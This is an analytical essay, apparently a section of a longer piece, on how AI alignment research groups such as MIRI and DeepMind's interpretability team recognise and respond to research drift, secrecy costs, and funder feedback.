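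A group can satisfy all three tests and still be drifting. It can choose a failure condition it will never meet, or think of an argument after making its decision. And a group that failed to foresee a good reason for changing course hasn't necessarily drifted.

### MIRI's agendas up to 2017

MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014. Soares later set the goal of developing, by 2020, a full theory of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about. This goal gave donors a way to check on the agenda.

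In 2016 MIRI added an agenda called "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". That year Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations would be useful if deep learning soon led to transformative AI, but the timing doesn't show that their doubts were connected to the new agenda. In a December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) put most of the agenda under "robust delegation", the branch of agent foundations about handing tasks to another agent safely. MIRI gave the agenda one line in the appeal and didn't mention how the work had gone, so a donor who had funded it could not tell whether MIRI had learned something or lost interest.

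In the same appeal, MIRI presented a new programme. It would keep working on agent foundations but also build software to try out its ideas, and it planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, mostly software engineers. It attributed the decision to a changed view of the strategic situation. A surplus also helped. MIRI had raised about $3.16 million that year, including one donation of $1.01 million and the first $1.25 million of a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy, and expected to spend only $1.9 million. It warned donors that most experiments don't work, but did not say what would make it abandon the programme.

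The programme's most ambitious aim, which Nate Soares described in MIRI's *2018 Update*, was to find a new basis for optimisation (the process by which an AI system gets better at a task) that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent. The idea grew out of work that Fallenstein had begun about three years earlier. Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected this research to end soon.

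### Judging progress by "deconfusion"

Soares said the old and new work shared a purpose, "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was a child who asks what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 would have been nearly as confused as the child, but a student today can avoid the confusion because later mathematicians worked out better concepts.

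Becoming less confused is a reasonable goal for early research, but it makes inward drift hard to detect, because the people who feel less confused are the ones doing the work. Soares admitted that outsiders would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the research of no practical interest. MIRI's researchers had their own ideas about which short-term achievements would show progress, but he did not give donors a list of them to check.

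His historical examples suggest a better test. If an idea has become clearer, someone who learns it from its inventor should be able to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations that other physicists could use. But MIRI postponed this test by keeping most of its ideas to itself.

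### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Under the policy that Soares announced in November 2018, MIRI would keep its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. One reason was that MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from them, because people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the work was for.

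The more unusual reason was that a good theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two kinds of mathematical idea. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number in a calculation, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should publish them widely. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the development of machine learning. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI would find.

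This worry had also begun to affect how people thought. Some of MIRI's researchers, including Soares, noticed that they avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and get useful criticism, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. He wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that it now seemed workable partly because money was less scarce. Donors' contributions had therefore made it easier for MIRI to withhold information that donors would need to judge its work.

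The outside reaction was more curious than hostile. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme response so far to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful that somebody had tried this, because others could learn from the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

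### The programme fails

In late 2019 MIRI reported that the new programme was making steady progress but that its concrete results were disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Progress was too slow given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive, and they preferred to look for a plan that might work in time.

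Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. The answer would have helped other researchers decide whether to try the same idea, which would make sense if MIRI had carried it out badly but not if the theory was wrong.

MIRI's change of course doesn't look like drift. It gave up its leaders' favourite project after about three years, when it was spending more than $7.4 million a year and no funder was forcing it to stop. It also cancelled that winter's formal fundraiser because it had no solid plan to present. A group that only wanted to keep going could have reported steady progress for another year.

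MIRI's account of the year was less complete on agent foundations, which continued alongside the failed programme. MIRI highlighted two new frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. These were parts of a theory of agents within the world, but Soares had set the full theory as the goal for 2020, and MIRI did not mention that goal.

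### What secrecy cost

Secrecy doesn't seem to have cost MIRI much money. MIRI raised about $5.1 million in 2018 and about $6.4 million in 2020. That is worrying for anyone who relies on donors as a check, because donors gave more after they lost most of their means of judging the research.

Other researchers lost more, because nobody outside MIRI could examine the failed programme to find out which of Soares's three explanations was right. A theorist MIRI had once supported later complained that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. If MIRI had published the details, those people could have seen how much of agent foundations the failure affected.

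Secrecy also slowed some of the people it was supposed to help. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa recalls a project in which a small team worked with Soares. The team worried that Soares's way of thinking might help build more capable AI, and might spread to companies like OpenAI if the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers. Kwa later decided that they had lacked good evidence for this and "should have shared more".

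He roughly estimated a 15 percent chance that this way of thinking would help people build more capable AI. Assuming it would, he thought it had a 15 percent chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50 percent chance if they talked to many people without publishing. The total risk was therefore about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent if they talked freely. Earlier he would have put the first chance at 45 percent, which makes the total risks about 7 and 22.5 percent. By his later figures, talking freely would have added about five percentage points of risk in return for criticism that the team badly needed.

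Soares replied that his agreement with the team's leader left such decisions to the leader's judgement. Kwa said that in practice the team preferred to ask Soares first. A policy can therefore restrict people more than its author intends, especially if they don't know which ideas he considers dangerous.

None of this proves the policy was a mistake. If MIRI had found something as useful as probability theory, secrecy might have prevented serious harm, and outsiders would never have known. But MIRI could have been more accountable by showing the work to a few outside experts in confidence and publishing their verdicts.

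### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and in 2023 made policy and communication its main work, a change it announced in January 2024. Its chief aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better. Alignment research would continue, but probably with a lower priority.

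MIRI gave two reasons for shifting its focus from research to persuasion. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. It also had more hope in persuasion, because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. The announcement included a dissent from someone at MIRI who thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. Publishing the dissent made the decision easier for donors to judge, because they could read the best internal argument against it.

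Whether this was a change of mission depends on what a donor thought they were paying for. MIRI's stated goal has long been to help humanity survive the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and a treaty and a theorem are both possible means to that goal. MIRI had already made a much larger change around 2003, when it stopped trying to speed up such AI and began trying to make it safe. But a donor who wanted someone to solve logical uncertainty would reasonably regard the new MIRI as a different charity. One critic predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

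In 2026 MIRI still works mainly on communication and policy, with a small amount of technical research alongside.

| Change | Reason MIRI gave | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning agenda, 2016 | Not clear from its later accounts | Possibly doubts about theory and deep learning |
| New programme, 2017 | A changed view of the strategic situation | Larger donations |
| Nondisclosure, 2018 | Speed, freer thinking and possible misuse of results | Easier funding |
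| End of the 2017 programme, 2020 | Progress too slow | The pace of AI development |
| Policy and communication, announced 2024 | Less hope in research, more in persuasion | New AI models and the public's response |

Judging by MIRI's explanations, no expert review, forum argument, prize or refused grant caused any of these changes. Donors made some of them affordable, but the pressure to change came mostly from progress in AI. MIRI seems to have noticed that its plans weren't working, and said so, without much help from anyone whose job was to check.

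### Wentworth's opposite worry

MIRI's history suggests that theorists need more feedback, but John Wentworth, who judged contest entries and offered the bounty on natural latents, thinks feedback has pushed most of the field off course. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

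Wentworth uses two imaginary newcomers to explain the problem. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and gets small but definite results. He feels encouraged, and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a disaster less likely.

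This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 researchers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 20 percent of those on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easy one produce results, and funders renew only the grants of those who do. After two years, four people are left on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters.

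Wentworth also thinks that researchers flinch when they glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin. They turn to something easier, then find a reason why the easier work is useful. He also blames recruitment through student clubs, which he thinks brings in people without enough technical knowledge to see a way into the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

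His evidence is thin. He assumes that most alignment research misses the important problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Alice and Bob are invented, and the rest comes mainly from his own conversations with researchers. His claim about recruitment also fits badly with figures from MATS, the fellowship programme. Someone at MATS replied that only about 20 percent of fellows in its previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals.

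The selection effect has better support, including from people who disagree with him about other things. One researcher said they kept producing papers for longer than was sensible, partly because short grants required visible progress. The person from MATS agreed that new researchers should not have to write competitive grant applications so soon, and wanted to let some of them explore for a year or two without a six-month deadline.

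The easy problems may be no less important. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that most work in any field is poor, and that people often misjudge which work is important. Many academics paid little attention to GPT-2, an early language model, and some researchers dismissed making models larger because the idea wasn't new. Wentworth answered that every field has plenty of bad work, and that his complaint was about which research gets attention. But he agreed that the study of networks' inner workings might be on track to solve the central problems if the field had about ten times as long.

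Another reply was that theorists don't agree on what the hard problems are. Christiano, for example, listed 27 points on which he disagreed with Yudkowsky. If most theorists' views on what the hard problems are turn out to be wrong, someone who refuses to be distracted may spend ten years on an irrelevant problem. The critic who made this reply also guessed that stubbornness had done as much damage to alignment research as the attraction of easy problems, and mentioned decision theory as an area that had received too much effort.

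Both dangers are real, but they need different remedies because inward drift comes from too little feedback and drift towards the tractable comes from feedback on the wrong thing. A funder that responds to MIRI's history by demanding a result every six months would get more people like Bob. When a group takes up an easier problem, the funder would do better to ask what finding would show that the easier problem has no bearing on the hard one. ARC's move from the vault to a numerical score needs this kind of test.

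### A team that can run experiments

Google DeepMind's interpretability group works for a company and can test its ideas on existing models. For some time it studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The hope is that people can recognise what each feature stands for.

In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders on "downstream tasks", meaning practical uses of the method, and made further research on them a lower priority. Neel Nanda and colleagues then published a plan, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Arb Research lists both posts among DeepMind's safety work for that year.

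The group's decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders easily passes two of the tests for learning, since an experimental result prompted it and the group announced it publicly. Practical tasks help because they let a team check whether a simpler method works as well as a new one, for instance at spotting harmful requests. Other researchers can repeat the experiment and argue about whether it was fair, which nobody could do with MIRI's abandoned programme.

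It is harder to tell whether the pragmatic plan is drift. A tool's poor results on practical tasks are a good reason to stop relying on it, but a much weaker reason to give up the goal of fully understanding a network. Wentworth might see the new plan as another case of choosing problems because they are easy to work on. Whether it is drift depends on how closely the practical tasks resemble the dangers of more capable models, which experiments on current models can only partly settle.

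### Publication pressure causes drift too

Academic researchers have the same problem, because they need a steady supply of papers. *What just happened* blames "publish or perish" for pushing machine learning theory towards whatever is easy to prove. For years, most reinforcement learning theory dealt with worlds small enough for a program to keep a table with an entry for every situation, which is unrealistic for most uses. Theorists also spent decades on models with fewer adjustable numbers than training examples, although modern neural networks often have far more. Ease of proof is a more tentative explanation for this second choice in the paper. Mission-funded researchers can avoid this pressure, unless their donors judge them by how many papers they publish.

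### What groups have tried

MIRI has tried dated predictions. Garrabrant, who led its work on agent foundations, predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 and then scored the published results. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest.

| Research area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent models a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
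| Handing tasks to another agent safely | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping a system's parts from working against it | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI explained that the low scores were not a good measure of its overall progress because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would disclose. The nondisclosure policy had ended one of the few practices that might have shown donors whether secrecy was working. MIRI could have kept making predictions by including private work and letting a trusted outsider score them.

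MIRI also published yearly plans and later compared them with what happened, but the comparisons were much more exact for money and staff than for research. It planned to spend $2.8 million in 2018 but spent about $3.75 million, and it explained where the extra money went and disclosed what it had paid to renovate its office. It wanted ten new researchers by the end of 2019, but had hired three by early that year and then expected six to eight in total. On the new research programme, it reported only that progress had been "steady and significant" but slower than it would have liked, without saying what its engineers had discovered.

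Planned end dates are common for grants and fellowships, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether they improve theoretical research. Their value depends on how likely a sound project is to look promising by the deadline. Suppose one project in ten is sound, and that 80 percent of sound projects and 20 percent of unsound ones look promising after three years. A project that doesn't look promising by then has less than a 3 percent chance of being sound, so stopping it is usually right. But a funder who always stops such projects will end one sound project in five. If only 30 percent of sound projects look promising after three years, the funder will end seven in ten of them, so a deadline that suits experiments could end most sound theoretical projects.

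Public retrospectives are cheaper, but researchers may need help writing them. Kwa had meant to write about his project ever since it ended, but couldn't get started. Two people from LessWrong each interviewed him for several hours, and he thought the account might never have appeared without them. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether Soares was unpleasant to work with, which disappointed Kwa, who had wanted to discuss secrecy and research methods. But other researchers did learn why the team had kept its ideas private and why Kwa had changed his mind. A funder could get more accounts like this by including money for an interviewer in the original grant.
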